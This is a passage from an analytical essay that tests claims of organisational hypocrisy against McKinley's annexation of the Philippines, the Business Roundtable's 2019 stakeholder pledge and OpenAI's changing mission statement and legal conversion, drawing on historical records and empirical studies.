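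Counting accusations is a poor way to measure hypocrisy. *When Aspirational Talk Backfires* (Lauriano, Reinecke and Etter, 2021) examines a cosmetics company that had won awards for sustainability. Its high aspirations had raised its employees' moral expectations, and when practice fell short, some of them concluded that the company was hypocritical. Employees' verdicts depended on whether they judged the company by its results or by its motives. The researchers infer that hypocrisy is not an objective feature of an organisation and that even highly committed organisations may face the charge. The first inference goes too far, since whether Brunsson's city built the school is a matter of fact. But a company that promises a great deal will disappoint more people than one that promises nothing, so counting complaints would make the second company look more honest.

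## President McKinley and the Philippines, 1898 to 1902

Niebuhr's longest example in *Moral Man and Immoral Society* is the American annexation of the Philippines. It suits the tests well because historians have since read the private papers of the men who made the decision, and the islands' later history is well known. Niebuhr called President William McKinley's speeches and state papers "a perfect mine for the cynic". Niebuhr took most of his quotations from *The Martial Spirit* by Millis (1931), a sardonic history of the Spanish-American War, and his account needs correcting in several places.

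### Two promises about Cuba

Cubans had been fighting for independence from Spain since 1895, and the Spanish army had forced country people into garrison towns and destroyed their farms. Many Americans wanted to intervene. In his annual message of December 1897, which Richardson (1902) reprinted in *A Compilation of the Messages and Papers of the Presidents*, McKinley considered his options and ruled out "forcible annexation", which he said "can not be thought of" and, by the American code of morality, "would be criminal aggression". He quoted the passage in his *Message to Congress on Cuba* in April 1898, shortly before the United States went to war with Spain.

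McKinley was speaking of Cuba both times, which Niebuhr doesn't mention. But he had appealed to a moral code, and it is hard to see why a code that forbids seizing one Spanish island should permit seizing thousands of others, even if a strict defender could say he never promised anything about the Philippines. By December 1898 his negotiators were demanding the Philippines. In that month's message, which the Miller Center reproduces, he recalled setting aside several options for Cuba, including forcible annexation, as "logically unfounded or practically inadmissible". He no longer used the word "criminal", though he may only have been summarising a long list. On the revision test, this looks more like quiet reinterpretation than open withdrawal.

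Congress made a more precise promise in the Teller Amendment, which Senator Henry Teller added to the resolution authorising the war. It said that the United States did not intend to keep Cuba once the island was at peace. Niebuhr thought that this alone had prevented annexation. Congress kept the promise in part, but publicly qualified it with the Platt Amendment, which the Cubans had to accept before the United States ended its occupation in 1902. The Platt Amendment allowed the United States to intervene in Cuba and have naval bases there, and American forces intervened again in 1906.

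Cubans still got their own government, while the United States governed the Filipinos, to whom Congress had promised nothing. Congress's promise to Cuba can't be the only reason for the difference, since Cuba was nearby and Americans had gone to war on its behalf. But the promise gave opponents of annexation a specific text to cite, which McKinley's remark about morality did not.

### Whether anyone planned it

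According to Niebuhr, a "little junta" led by Theodore Roosevelt and Senator Henry Cabot Lodge planned the war so that the United States would acquire the Philippines. Zelikow (2017), in *Why Did America Cross the Pacific?*, calls the usual story about their role a myth that Lodge later embellished. In that story, Roosevelt, then second in command at the Navy Department, and Lodge used a day when the navy secretary was out of the office to arrange the order for Commodore George Dewey to attack the islands. The navy had settled on an attack on Manila by the summer of 1897, the secretary reviewed the February orders when he came back, and McKinley approved the attack himself in late April after hesitating for several days.

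The planners had a mundane reason for choosing Manila. Once war began, neutral ports such as Hong Kong would have to turn American warships away, and the nearest American coaling station was in Hawaii. Unless Dewey's squadron captured a harbour, it would have to sail home and miss the war.

Dewey destroyed the Spanish squadron on 1 May 1898. About a month later, McKinley secretly offered Spain peace if it gave up Cuba, Puerto Rico and one coaling station in the Philippines. Spain could keep the rest of the Philippines. He hid the offer from most of his cabinet because it would have outraged the public. Spain chose to fight on. McKinley would hardly have made this offer if he had gone to war to get the Philippines, so Niebuhr's claim is wrong about his intentions. Even Lodge was arguing that summer for keeping only Luzon, the main island, and trading the rest to Britain.

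Some influential men did want an empire, and the navy's planners hoped that taking Manila would give the United States "a controlling voice" in the islands' future. McKinley wrote in an undated note that "when the war is over we must keep what we want". He told his negotiators that the country had acquired its new duties "without any design on our part", which was roughly true of how the war began but less true of how it ended.

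The secret offer is also awkward for McKinley. In June he was willing to leave more than seven million people under Spanish rule, but by November he thought duty forbade it. In the meantime, Spain's authority had collapsed and he had learned much more about the islands. Even so, if he was willing to bargain that duty away in June, it was not as inescapable as he later said.

### From one harbour to the whole archipelago

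In September McKinley was still inclined to take no more than Luzon. General Francis Greene, just back from Manila, gave him a written list of five options and argued that four were hopeless. Greene claimed that Spain could not regain control without a civil war, that the Filipinos would fall into anarchy if left alone, that giving the islands to Germany or Japan would be cowardly, and that a joint protectorate would leave one country with all the responsibility. He concluded that the United States would have to take all the islands. McKinley replied that this was "very advanced doctrine" and that he wasn't prepared for it, but he had accepted it by the end of October.

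On 13 November Secretary of State John Hay cabled the negotiators to insist on the whole archipelago, explaining that "questions of duty and humanity" had left the president no other answer. According to Millis, Hay also told them in the same cable to pay Spain up to $20 million if necessary. Niebuhr quotes the explanation but omits the instruction about payment. Spain accepted the full $20 million.

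American troops then held the city of Manila and little else. A Filipino government under Emilio Aguinaldo had declared independence and controlled most of Luzon. Its envoy, Felipe Agoncillo, had met McKinley in Washington. Agoncillo wanted independence but would accept an American protectorate or, failing that, an American colony. He ruled out only a return to Spanish rule.

On 21 December McKinley wrote instructions for the army to proclaim "in the most public manner" that the Americans came "not as invaders or conquerors, but as friends". Niebuhr saw in this "an almost perfect touch of dishonesty". His case would have been stronger if he had quoted the letter's opening, which appears in *McKinley Cables Otis, December 27, 1898* and tells the secretary of war that American victories had "practically effected the conquest of the Philippine Islands". McKinley presumably meant conquest from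 Spain, but the Filipinos who held the territory had little reason to care about the distinction.

Fighting broke out around Manila in early February 1899. Two days later the Senate ratified the treaty with one vote more than it needed. The Americans soon drove Aguinaldo's army into the hills, and a guerrilla war followed in which soldiers committed many atrocities. Historians usually estimate that the war had killed more than 4,200 Americans and about 20,000 Filipino fighters by its official end in 1902, and that as many as 200,000 Filipino civilians also died, mostly from hunger and disease. The civilian figure is uncertain, partly because a cholera epidemic struck in the last year of the war.

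### The story of the prayer

Niebuhr's best-known piece of evidence is also his weakest. He quotes McKinley telling a group of clergymen that he had paced the floor of the White House at night and knelt to pray. McKinley said he then concluded that he had to take all the islands and "uplift and civilise and Christianise" the Filipinos, most of whom were already Catholic, and that he slept soundly afterward.

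The story comes from *Interview with President McKinley* (Rusling, 1903). James Rusling, a Methodist lawyer, visited the White House with a church delegation in November 1899, a year after the decision. He published his recollection in a church newspaper more than three years later, when McKinley was dead and could not correct it. Zelikow thinks we cannot tell whether the florid piety was Rusling's or a style McKinley adopted for this audience. McKinley did not talk that way to his colleagues.

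Niebuhr also gives only part of the speech, which makes McKinley appear to claim a purely religious motive. In Rusling's version, McKinley tells a room of churchmen that France and Germany were "our commercial rivals in the Orient", so handing them the islands would be "bad business and discreditable". Nobody seems to have found this embarrassing. The full version makes him look less like a schemer who hid his interests behind religion. It fits Niebuhr's own theory better, since Niebuhr thought people mix interest with principle without noticing.

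Only the scene of the president on his knees depends on Rusling's memory. Greene's list from September 1898 contains nearly the same reasons as Rusling's account, and a lawyer who heard McKinley explain himself that November wrote down a similar account immediately afterwards. Hay's cable contains the appeal to duty and humanity.

### What McKinley said in private

The private-record test does not support the idea that McKinley was lying about his reluctance. In January 1899 he asked Jacob Schurman, the president of Cornell University, to lead a commission to the islands. Schurman objected that he had never wanted the Philippines. McKinley answered that he hadn't either, "but in the end there was no alternative". He later said much the same to William Howard Taft, who led the next commission. When a visitor congratulated him on the public's confidence, he replied that he could foresee "nothing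 but anxiety for the next two years".

Officials did not hide their interest in trade and naval power either. William Day, who led the peace negotiators, wrote an opinion in October 1898 that the State Department later published. He proposed taking only some of the islands, and the advantages he listed included a base for the navy and for commerce, and responsibility for people "to whom we owe obligation". Senator Albert Beveridge was less restrained and boasted in a speech of owning a nugget of pure gold from a Philippine creek. The Columbus Journal (1900) printed the speech for its Nebraska readers.

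These records make a deliberate lie unlikely, but they can't show whether McKinley deceived himself or judged honestly. Niebuhr named McKinley among the statesmen whose moral language served partly to reconcile their policy with their own conscience, so he didn't regard him as a simple liar either.

McKinley received conflicting reports about the Filipinos. In June 1898 Dewey reported that they were "more capable of self-government than the natives of Cuba", though by October he thought they seemed unable to govern. Frank Bourns, an army surgeon who knew the islands well, complained in a letter that reached McKinley's papers that hardly any other American officers had tried to find out what the Filipinos wanted, and warned that this could lead to war. McKinley took such warnings into account and repeatedly told his commander to be conciliatory. But when the fighting began, his reaction was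 "How foolish those people are."

### Protection without ownership

The conflict test is hard to apply to the annexation as a whole, because it isn't clear that taking the islands served American interests. Zelikow, a historian and former diplomat who is sympathetic to McKinley, argues that the president expected the islands to be a burden and accepted them out of duty. The islands never brought great gains in trade.

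A better test is Agoncillo's request in January 1899 for "absolute independence" with American protection against other countries. The United States would have borne much of the cost of defending the islands and had little control over them, but if its aim was the Filipinos' good, there was a case for agreeing. Greene objected that a country that protected the islands would end up having to govern them. There was also a real danger from other powers. Germany had sent a squadron to Manila Bay that was stronger than Dewey's, and it bought most of Spain's remaining Pacific islands. Yet the United States soon let Cuba govern itself while keeping other powers out.

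The two sides nearly reached a compromise in the spring of 1899, when Schurman offered local self-government under an American governor. The Filipino congress voted unanimously to accept, but Aguinaldo's leading general arrested the ministers who favoured peace. Schurman was open to a ceasefire and wanted stronger guarantees for the Filipinos. His fellow commissioners wanted to fight until the Filipinos submitted, and McKinley deferred to one of them, his commander. McKinley was willing to give the Filipinos schools and a growing share in their own government, but he would not give up American sovereignty to avoid a war. That refusal is the strongest evidence against his claim to be acting for their benefit, though the Filipino side was partly to blame for the failed peace.

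### The critics and the schools

Some Americans noticed the problem at the time. Moorfield Storey, a Boston lawyer, asked why 1.6 million Cubans had a right to govern themselves when eight million Filipinos did not. Congressman John Sharp Williams said that six months earlier, the men now talking of a moral obligation hadn't known where the Philippines were. "Who made us God's globe-trotting vice-regents to forestall misgovernment everywhere?" he asked. Republicans such as Senator George Hoar and House Speaker Thomas Reed opposed their own president. Roosevelt could not understand how "men of ordinary patriotism" could think of rejecting the treaty. He took moral criticism as a lack of patriotism, as Niebuhr would expect a nationalist to do.

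The critics also had mixed motives. Democrats saw a chance to damage the administration, and some opponents of annexation wanted nothing to do with Filipinos because of their race. Even so, the critics had pointed out the contradiction by the winter of 1898, and no senator could claim otherwise.

Niebuhr grants that the United States then did "a rather creditable job of education and sanitation". Zelikow goes further and doubts that immediate independence would have made the Philippines more peaceful or prosperous, given the threat from other empires and the divisions among Filipinos. He may be right, but nobody can check, and the comparison has to include the people who died in the war.

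Even if the schools and clinics did as much good as their defenders believe, that would not show that the United States took the islands in order to build them, or that it had to own the country to do so. McKinley could have sincerely wanted to help the Filipinos, and Americans could have helped them, while the government presented its decision to rule them as a duty to them. An investigator therefore has to ask separately whether a group believes its claim, whether others benefit, and whether the benefit required the power the group took.

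### Peffer's prediction

Nathaniel Peffer, an American writer on Asia whom Niebuhr quotes, thought arguments about whether Filipinos were fit to govern themselves were irrelevant. However wise they became, he wrote, the United States would not free them, even in a hundred years, "if American interests were to lose thereby". In 1932 Niebuhr believed events were already proving Peffer right. Support for independence was growing in the United States because American sugar producers wanted it. Philippine sugar entered the country free of tariffs, and independence would end that exemption.

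Congress passed an independence act in 1934, and the Philippines became independent on 4 July 1946. Peffer would have expected this if American interests no longer stood to lose from it. Independence would rid American sugar producers of a competitor, and army planners, who thought the islands too hard to defend, had wanted to withdraw since the 1920s. The United States also kept large military bases in the country until 1992.

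But a government that had always meant to free the Filipinos when they were ready might also have done so in 1934, so independence alone does little to decide between the two explanations. The timing favours Peffer somewhat, because Congress had promised independence in 1916 on the vague condition of a stable government, but set a timetable only once powerful American groups wanted to be rid of the islands. The timing could also be explained by the Democrats, who had long been friendlier to independence and had just won control of Congress and the presidency. Congress never faced the decisive test, a vote on independence at a time when it would clearly have seriously harmed American interests.

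## The Business Roundtable's 2019 promise to serve all stakeholders

In August 2019, the heads of 181 companies signed a statement from the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies. They promised to run their firms for the benefit of all their stakeholders: customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Nobody can compare the annexation of the Philippines with the conduct of a similar government that made no moral claim, but researchers can compare the companies that signed this statement with the thousands that did not. Those who have done so have reached different conclusions.

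### A promise without trade-offs

The Business Roundtable had held since 1997 that corporations "exist principally to serve shareholders". In 2019 it replaced this principle with a new statement, which it said would promote "An Economy That Serves All Americans" (Business Roundtable, 2019). The signatories promised to pay employees fairly, train them, deal ethically with suppliers and protect the environment. They gave no figures or dates, so it is hard to say what would count as breaking the promise.

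The Roundtable had already told companies in 1997 to look after their stakeholders where this helped shareholders. To go further in 2019, the signatories would have had to say what they would do when the interests of shareholders and other stakeholders clashed. Instead, the Roundtable said that "the interests of all stakeholders are inseparable in the long term", which is very close to the harmony of interests that Carr criticised in 1939.

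Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School thought this plainly wrong. *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020) points out that a profitable company that already pays enough to attract good staff can raise wages further or pay a larger dividend, but it can't spend the same money on both. The paper also notes that two of the Roundtable's four examples of how companies would meet their commitments were requests to the government, for a higher federal minimum wage and for student aid to part-time students.

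### Who approved the statement

A company's board normally votes on major decisions, such as a merger or a change of strategy. Bebchuk and Tallarita reasoned that chief executives who expected the statement to change their companies would have asked the board to approve it. They wrote to the press offices of 173 signatory companies to ask who had approved the decision to sign, and 48 gave a clear answer. At 47 of these, the chief executive had approved it without the board's approval. Two of the 47 added that the chief executive had consulted the board or usually did.

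Nearly three-quarters of the companies gave no usable answer. Bebchuk and Tallarita see no reason to think that these companies' boards were more likely to have voted than the boards of companies that did answer. That seems right, because a company whose board had voted would have looked good by saying so, though some press officers may not have known whether it had.

Joshua Bolten, the Roundtable's president, replied in the *Financial Times* that most signatories believed they were already trying to run their companies this way, "so why would they need to get board approval?" Bebchuk and Tallarita took this as a concession, since they had argued that the signatories did not expect to change anything.

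The survey can't distinguish chief executives who signed for the publicity from those who sincerely believed that their companies already served everybody, because neither group would have consulted the board. It is evidence against the signatories having intended a major change of course, as most newspapers had reported. Bolten's explanation leaves open whether the chief executives were right about their companies. Niebuhr would have expected them to think well of themselves whether or not they were right.

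### What the companies told their shareholders

In a second study, *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) collected more than 600 documents from 128 American public companies that had signed the statement. They argued that if the statement was a real commitment, companies would start writing it into their rules over the next two years.

After the statement, 105 of the companies updated their governance guidelines, in which a board sets out whom its directors serve. Only nine changed the wording about the company's purpose, and 57 kept an explicit commitment to shareholders alone. Apple revised its guidelines on the statement's first anniversary and kept a sentence that mentioned the long-term interests of shareholders and no one else. Of the 128 sets of bylaws, which are legally binding, only Procter & Gamble's had a provision for directors to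 consider the interests of ordinary employees. All the companies paid directors partly in shares, and none linked directors' pay to the treatment of any other group.

Some shareholders submitted 42 proposals at 26 companies that had signed the statement, asking boards to review their practices in light of it, put employees on the board or take other steps to carry it out. The companies opposed every proposal, and 17 of the 26 said explicitly that they already followed the statement's principles. JPMorgan Chase, whose chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had chaired the Roundtable when it issued the statement, argued through its lawyers that the statement "does not subject the Company to any new commitments". Apple's lawyers wrote that its chief executive's signature "did not represent a shift in strategy".

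These letters are less damning than they look, because the companies' lawyers had a tactical reason to say that nothing needed to change. The companies were asking the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, for permission to leave the proposals off the ballot, and one accepted ground is that a company has already substantially done what the proposal asks. But 11 companies made the same argument directly to shareholders when proposals did reach a vote, where they had no such rule to satisfy.

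So the Roundtable told the public that it was abandoning shareholder primacy, while its members told investors that they were carrying on as before. As with the promised school in Brunsson's city, this could have happened without anyone lying. The Roundtable's staff wrote for newspapers, the companies' lawyers wrote for the SEC, and both groups may have believed what they wrote.

*America's top CEOs didn't live up to their promises in Business Roundtable letter* (Colvin, 2021) quotes a Roundtable spokeswoman who called the idea that the statement required new bylaws and guidelines "deeply flawed". She said that signatories believed companies cannot prosper for long without investing in their stakeholders, and that existing law already allowed such investment. On its anniversary page, the Business Roundtable adds that the best chief executives had long worked this way and signed partly to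 challenge themselves to do more. Its evidence for members' commitment comes from its internal surveys.

The spokeswoman has a point, because a company can treat its workers well under bylaws that never mention them. The law also limits what boards can write. About 70% of the American companies that signed are incorporated in Delaware, where courts expect directors to serve shareholders. But Delaware companies can avoid this limit by becoming public benefit corporations. Shareholders of Bank of America, BlackRock, Chevron and Goldman Sachs, among others, proposed that their companies do so, and the boards objected. Bank of America's directors called the change unnecessary and said there was little precedent for it at a company of their size. That may be a sound reason for caution, but they still declined an available way to make the promise more binding.

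### Did the signatories behave better?

Documents can show what a company's leaders thought they had promised, but not how they treated anyone. In its defence, the Roundtable claimed that the signatories already served their stakeholders well and would do more. *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) tested both claims using records of penalties for breaking federal law.

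They studied 141 of the original signatories and 3,961 other public companies. Signatories are unusually large, so a simple comparison would have been unfair. The researchers gave more weight to the non-signatories that most resembled them, until the two groups matched in the average and spread of their market value, profitability, growth, debt and other features. They then estimated an equation that, without its technical details, looks like this:

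violation = b₁ × signatory + b₂ × signatory × after signing + other factors

Here "signatory" is 1 for companies that signed and 0 for the rest, and "after signing" is 1 in 2020 and 0 in 2018. The coefficient b₁ would be negative if signatories had behaved better all along, and b₂ would be if they had improved relative to their peers after signing.

The estimate of b₁ was positive. Signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely than their peers to have received a federal penalty in a given year. About 54% of companies in the sample received one. The gap was 14.3 points for labour violations and 10.8 points for environmental ones. The estimate of b₂ was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so there was no sign of improvement. Signatories also emitted more carbon per dollar of revenue and spent about 4.4 times as much on lobbying, although the lobbying gap is much smaller among companies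 that lobby at all.

The 21-point difference may mean less than it seems to. Many of the violations are minor, and the median fine for a workplace safety offence is under $10,000. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found no significant difference between the groups in major settlements over pay and discrimination, securities cases, chief executives' pay or board independence. More than half the signatories belong to the S&P 500, an index of leading American companies, so some may have few close peers among the companies that didn't sign. Companies with more factories also get more visits from inspectors, and matching on financial measures may not fully correct for that.

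These objections mostly concern b₁. They give little support to the claim that signatories improved, since a company has roughly as many factories the year after signing as the year before. A better objection to the finding of no improvement is that 2020 was the first year of the pandemic and too soon to expect much. The researchers repeated the test with data from two years before the statement and two years after it, and again found no improvement in compliance, but they accept that compliance might improve later.

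Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, are the main dissenters. They agree that the statement did not reject the duty to shareholders, but they argue that investors can still learn something from who signed it. Their argument assumes that some chief executives share the statement's values and others don't. Any signatory who later acts against the statement risks public shaming and a reputation for dishonesty. Insincere executives are more likely to do this, so signing is riskier for them on average, and they should be less likely to sign. A signature would then be some evidence of sincerity, though weak.

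Dammann and Lawrence's data support this. They used ESG scores, which commercial agencies publish to rate companies on environmental, social and governance matters. In 2019, signatories scored higher than other companies on employees, communities, human rights, emissions and resource use. Their scores on employees and communities rose further in the following years. Signatories were also slightly more likely to end their business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Signatories' share prices rose relative to others when the statement came out, but Dammann and Lawrence warn that this result may be a statistical artefact.

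Both teams found that signatories have better ESG scores, but they disagree about what the scores measure. Raghunandan and Rajgopal had earlier found that the scores rise with how much a company chooses to disclose and don't correlate with its emissions or its record of obeying the law. If so, the scores partly measure how much a company talks about its responsibilities, and are poor evidence that it acts on them. On labour and the environment, the two subjects both teams studied, the penalties deserve more weight because the records come from government agencies rather than the companies. But penalty records leave out anything a company does beyond what the law requires, such as offering generous pay or good training.

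Leaving Russia is harder to dismiss as evidence, since companies that left gave up business there. Still, the effect was small, customers and employees were pressing famous companies to leave, and nobody had Russia in mind when drafting the statement. Some signatories may have left on principle and others to protect their brands.

### What sellers bargained for

When a company is doing well, its managers can treat workers generously and say, often correctly, that this is good for shareholders too. When the company is sold, the interests of the two groups diverge. Shareholders who sell for cash gain nothing from the workers' later loyalty, and any protection the managers obtain for workers may lower the price the buyer will pay.

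Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, in *Stakeholder Capitalism in the Time of COVID* (2023), examined all 122 acquisitions of American public companies worth over $1 billion announced between April 2020 and March 2022. The deals were worth more than $800 billion in total, and the acquired companies employed almost 650,000 people. Sellers often negotiated at length and over several rounds of offers. They obtained an average premium of 37% over the market price for their shareholders, more than $200 billion in all, and large payments for themselves. They largely obtained nothing for employees, not even payments for those the buyer might dismiss, and little or nothing for suppliers, customers or communities. One per cent of the premium would have provided about $3,000 for each employee.

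The researchers checked several innocent explanations. One was that the law left directors little choice, because a Delaware doctrine known as *Revlon* often requires directors who sell control of a company to seek the best price for shareholders. But the results were the same for deals outside that doctrine and for deals in states whose laws expressly let directors consider other groups. The results also didn't depend on whether the seller was in financial distress, whether shareholders approved the deal by a wide margin, or whether the company had a high ESG rating.

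Of the three Harvard studies, this one provides the best evidence of what executives do when interests conflict, but it is not strictly a test of the Roundtable's promise. Bebchuk and colleagues chose companies that had been bought, whether or not their chief executives had signed the promise. A sale is also unusual, and a manager who neglects workers when selling the company may have treated them well for years because doing so was profitable.

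### What carries over to AI companies

These researchers weren't writing about AI companies, so applying their methods there is an inference. The document review is the easiest to apply. Anyone can compare an AI company's mission statement with its charter and bylaws, and check whom the directors must serve and what their pay depends on. OpenAI and Anthropic have already adopted the legal form that Bank of America's board turned down. This counts in their favour, but only to a limited extent, because Delaware's statute lets only shareholders sue to enforce the balance between profit and purpose. Privately held companies also file far fewer public documents.

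The comparison of violations would work poorly for AI companies. Raghunandan and Rajgopal could compare 141 signatories with thousands of other companies, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI. The three leading ones all say they serve humanity, so there is no similar group without that claim to compare them with. An investigator can compare one company with another, or with its own past, but a new chief executive or a new law could easily account for any difference. The dispute over ESG scores is also a warning for anyone who grades AI companies on safety, since a company may score well because it publishes a lot.

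AI companies' promises are also harder to check than the Roundtable signatories' promises about wages, suppliers and pollution, which others could check within a year or two. AI companies promise benefits from a technology they are still developing, so they can answer almost any disappointing result by saying the benefits are still to come.

Sales are more promising as evidence, because their terms are fixed at a definite time. AI companies sell stakes to investors, change their legal form and buy one another, and each time the parties write down who gets what. If a company's leaders accept less money or control to get something enforceable for the public, that is evidence for their claim, and we can have it long before anyone can tell whether the technology has benefited humanity.

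## OpenAI's mission statement and its conversion to a business, 2015 to 2026

OpenAI began as a charity and now runs one of the world's most valuable businesses. It changed its legal form in 2019 and again in 2025, and each time it had to agree with investors on who would get the money and who would be in charge. American charities must describe their mission in their yearly tax returns, so OpenAI's returns provide a dated record of how it worded its mission. This makes OpenAI a good subject for the revision test.

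### The wording in the tax returns

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in December 2015. In the founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it would advance digital intelligence in whatever way was most likely to help humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders wanted a leading research institution that could "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". They saw the problem of group self-interest that Niebuhr had written about, and tried to solve it by having no shareholders.

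OpenAI's first tax return repeated this goal almost word for word. The IRS can use the mission stated on a return to judge whether a charity should keep its tax exemption, so the wording has some legal weight. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the returns for 2016 to 2024 and marked every edit to the mission.

| Return for | What OpenAI wrote or changed |
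|---|---|
| 2016 | Benefit humanity as a whole, free of any need for financial return; help the world build safe AI; share plans and capabilities openly |
| 2018 | Dropped the sentence about working in a larger community and sharing openly |
| 2020 | Dropped "as a whole" after "humanity" |
| 2021 | Made it the mission "to build general-purpose artificial intelligence"; replaced helping the world build safe AI with developing and deploying it itself |
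| 2022 | Added "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Replaced everything with one sentence: the mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

In 2021 OpenAI changed its stated aim from helping the world build safe AI to building the AI itself. It also stopped describing its work as "most likely" to benefit humanity and wrote that the technology "benefits humanity". This growing certainty is consistent with Niebuhr's account of group hypocrisy. But OpenAI had been building advanced models for years by then, so the new wording also described its work more accurately.

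The phrase about financial return last appeared in OpenAI's tax filing for 2023, four years after the organization began taking investors' money. OpenAI could defend the phrase as literally true, because it had told those investors that it had no obligation to make a profit, but few people reading the filing would have guessed that it had investors. Dropping the phrase made the mission statement more honest, but it also removed a promise that had made OpenAI's claim to serve everyone easier to believe. OpenAI kept that claim and even widened "humanity" to "all of humanity".

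### Whether OpenAI deleted safety

Most of the criticism has concerned the deletion of the word "safely". Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that the word had been in every earlier return. Her list of the texts shows it only in the returns for 2022 and 2023, although all the earlier ones mention "safe" AI technology. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who first noticed the deletion, took it as an explicit signal that OpenAI was putting profits ahead of the safety of its products. *OpenAI Report Card*, published by critics in October 2026, also accuses the company of having "quietly dropped" safety from its mission.

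The short sentence was not new, however. It had been in the OpenAI Charter, a one-page statement of principles, since April 2018. There OpenAI wrote that its mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Clark (2018), who then worked for OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, used the same words in testimony to Congress that month. Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition that includes former OpenAI employees, pointed out in an open letter that OpenAI's articles of incorporation also contained them. For years OpenAI used a long version of its mission in its tax returns and the short one elsewhere. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2020) still had the long version two years after the Charter.

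The deletion of "safely" is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI had stopped caring about safety. A company that had stopped caring might well delete the word, but so might one that was bringing an old form into line with its Charter. The timing and context raise the likelihood ratio only slightly above 1. The return became public in November 2025, just after OpenAI had finished converting its business, and it gives the short sentence without the commitment to build "safe and beneficial AGI" that immediately follows it in the Charter.

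OpenAI also claims less for itself in the new wording, an improvement the critics overlook. From 2021 to 2023 it told the tax authorities that its mission was to build AGI. Its mission now is to ensure that AGI benefits people, whoever builds it.

The *Report Card* counts four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved in roughly two years. Moving people to other teams doesn't have to mean less safety work, but it is stronger evidence than a word on a tax form.

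OpenAI has also changed its founding announcement. In the copy that Conn posted that day in *OpenAI Announced* (2015), OpenAI wanted AI to be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) has the same words. The announcement on OpenAI's website still has its 2015 date, but the phrase is now "as possible". This might be what Christensen and colleagues call re-narration, in which a company edits its past. It might equally be an editor tidying an awkward phrase, since the 2016 tax return already lacked "safely" at that point. Either way, a company should disclose that it has changed a dated statement.

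### Two changes of legal form

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company controlled by the nonprofit. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, and anything above it would belong to the nonprofit. All of them signed agreements that the obligation to the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. In May 2023 Altman, by then chief executive, described the arrangement to a Senate committee. According to Not For Private Gain, he listed the nonprofit's control, the cap, a majority of independent directors and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI, and said this structure kept OpenAI focused on its long-term mission.

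Nineteen months later OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A new public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would pursue charitable projects in health care, education and science. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there, began to negotiate with OpenAI. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and in October the attorneys general allowed a revised conversion to go ahead.

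Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit's board appoints the new company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the nonprofit can stop the release of a model. The company must also publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission. These conditions partly answer Ebrahim's worry that nobody could hold the boards to safety once the word "safely" was removed from the mission statement. It also helps that the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the mission as including "safe development and distribution".

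OpenAI still gave up the cap on investors' profits and the nonprofit's special right to govern AGI. Outside safety and security, the directors now balance the mission against shareholders' interests, whereas before 2025 the mission always came first. The Not For Private Gain coalition's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) calls the result a substantial improvement on the first proposal but still "inherently contrary" to the charitable mission.

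OpenAI did well on one part of the revision test, because it announced the change and gave its reasons. But it had told Congress that the safeguards protected its mission, and by the end of the following year it was treating them as obstacles. It also seems to have kept nonprofit control largely because officials insisted. Delaware's attorney general credits her office's "engagement and prompting", while OpenAI says its board made the decision after consulting civic leaders and both attorneys general's offices. The founders deserve some credit, because they chose to make OpenAI a charity. This gave public officials a power over it that its later leaders could not simply discard, which counts in its favor on the control test.

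### What counted as AGI

The nonprofit's right to govern AGI affected Microsoft most, since it had invested in OpenAI from 2019 and provided much of its computing power. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so a great deal of money depended on how AGI was defined. The Charter's definition depends on how much human work AI can do better than people. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the two companies had privately agreed on a different definition in 2023. Under that agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI when it had systems that could generate about $100 billion in profit, the most that its earliest investors could receive.

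Such a term makes sense in a contract, because a court must be able to apply it and "most economically valuable work" is too vague. The figure also fits the cap, under which investors would get what they were owed and humanity would get the rest. But a system could do most human work for some time before it could earn that much. Microsoft would meanwhile have kept its rights to a technology that, as Altman had told Congress, OpenAI explicitly reserved for the nonprofit. If the report is right, OpenAI defined the most important word in its mission one way in public and another way in a contract.

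The exclusion has since ended. Not For Private Gain dates its end to the October 2025 conversion, while Willison (2026), who traced the wording through OpenAI's web pages in a separate post, thinks it ended on 27 April 2026.

### The promise to stop competing

In its Charter, OpenAI worries that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

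Keeping this promise might require OpenAI to give up most of its commercial value, so it would be a far better conflict test than turning down a contract. OpenAI used to draw attention to the promise for that reason. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), the company cited the promise and its cap on profits, which it removed in 2025, as ways it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

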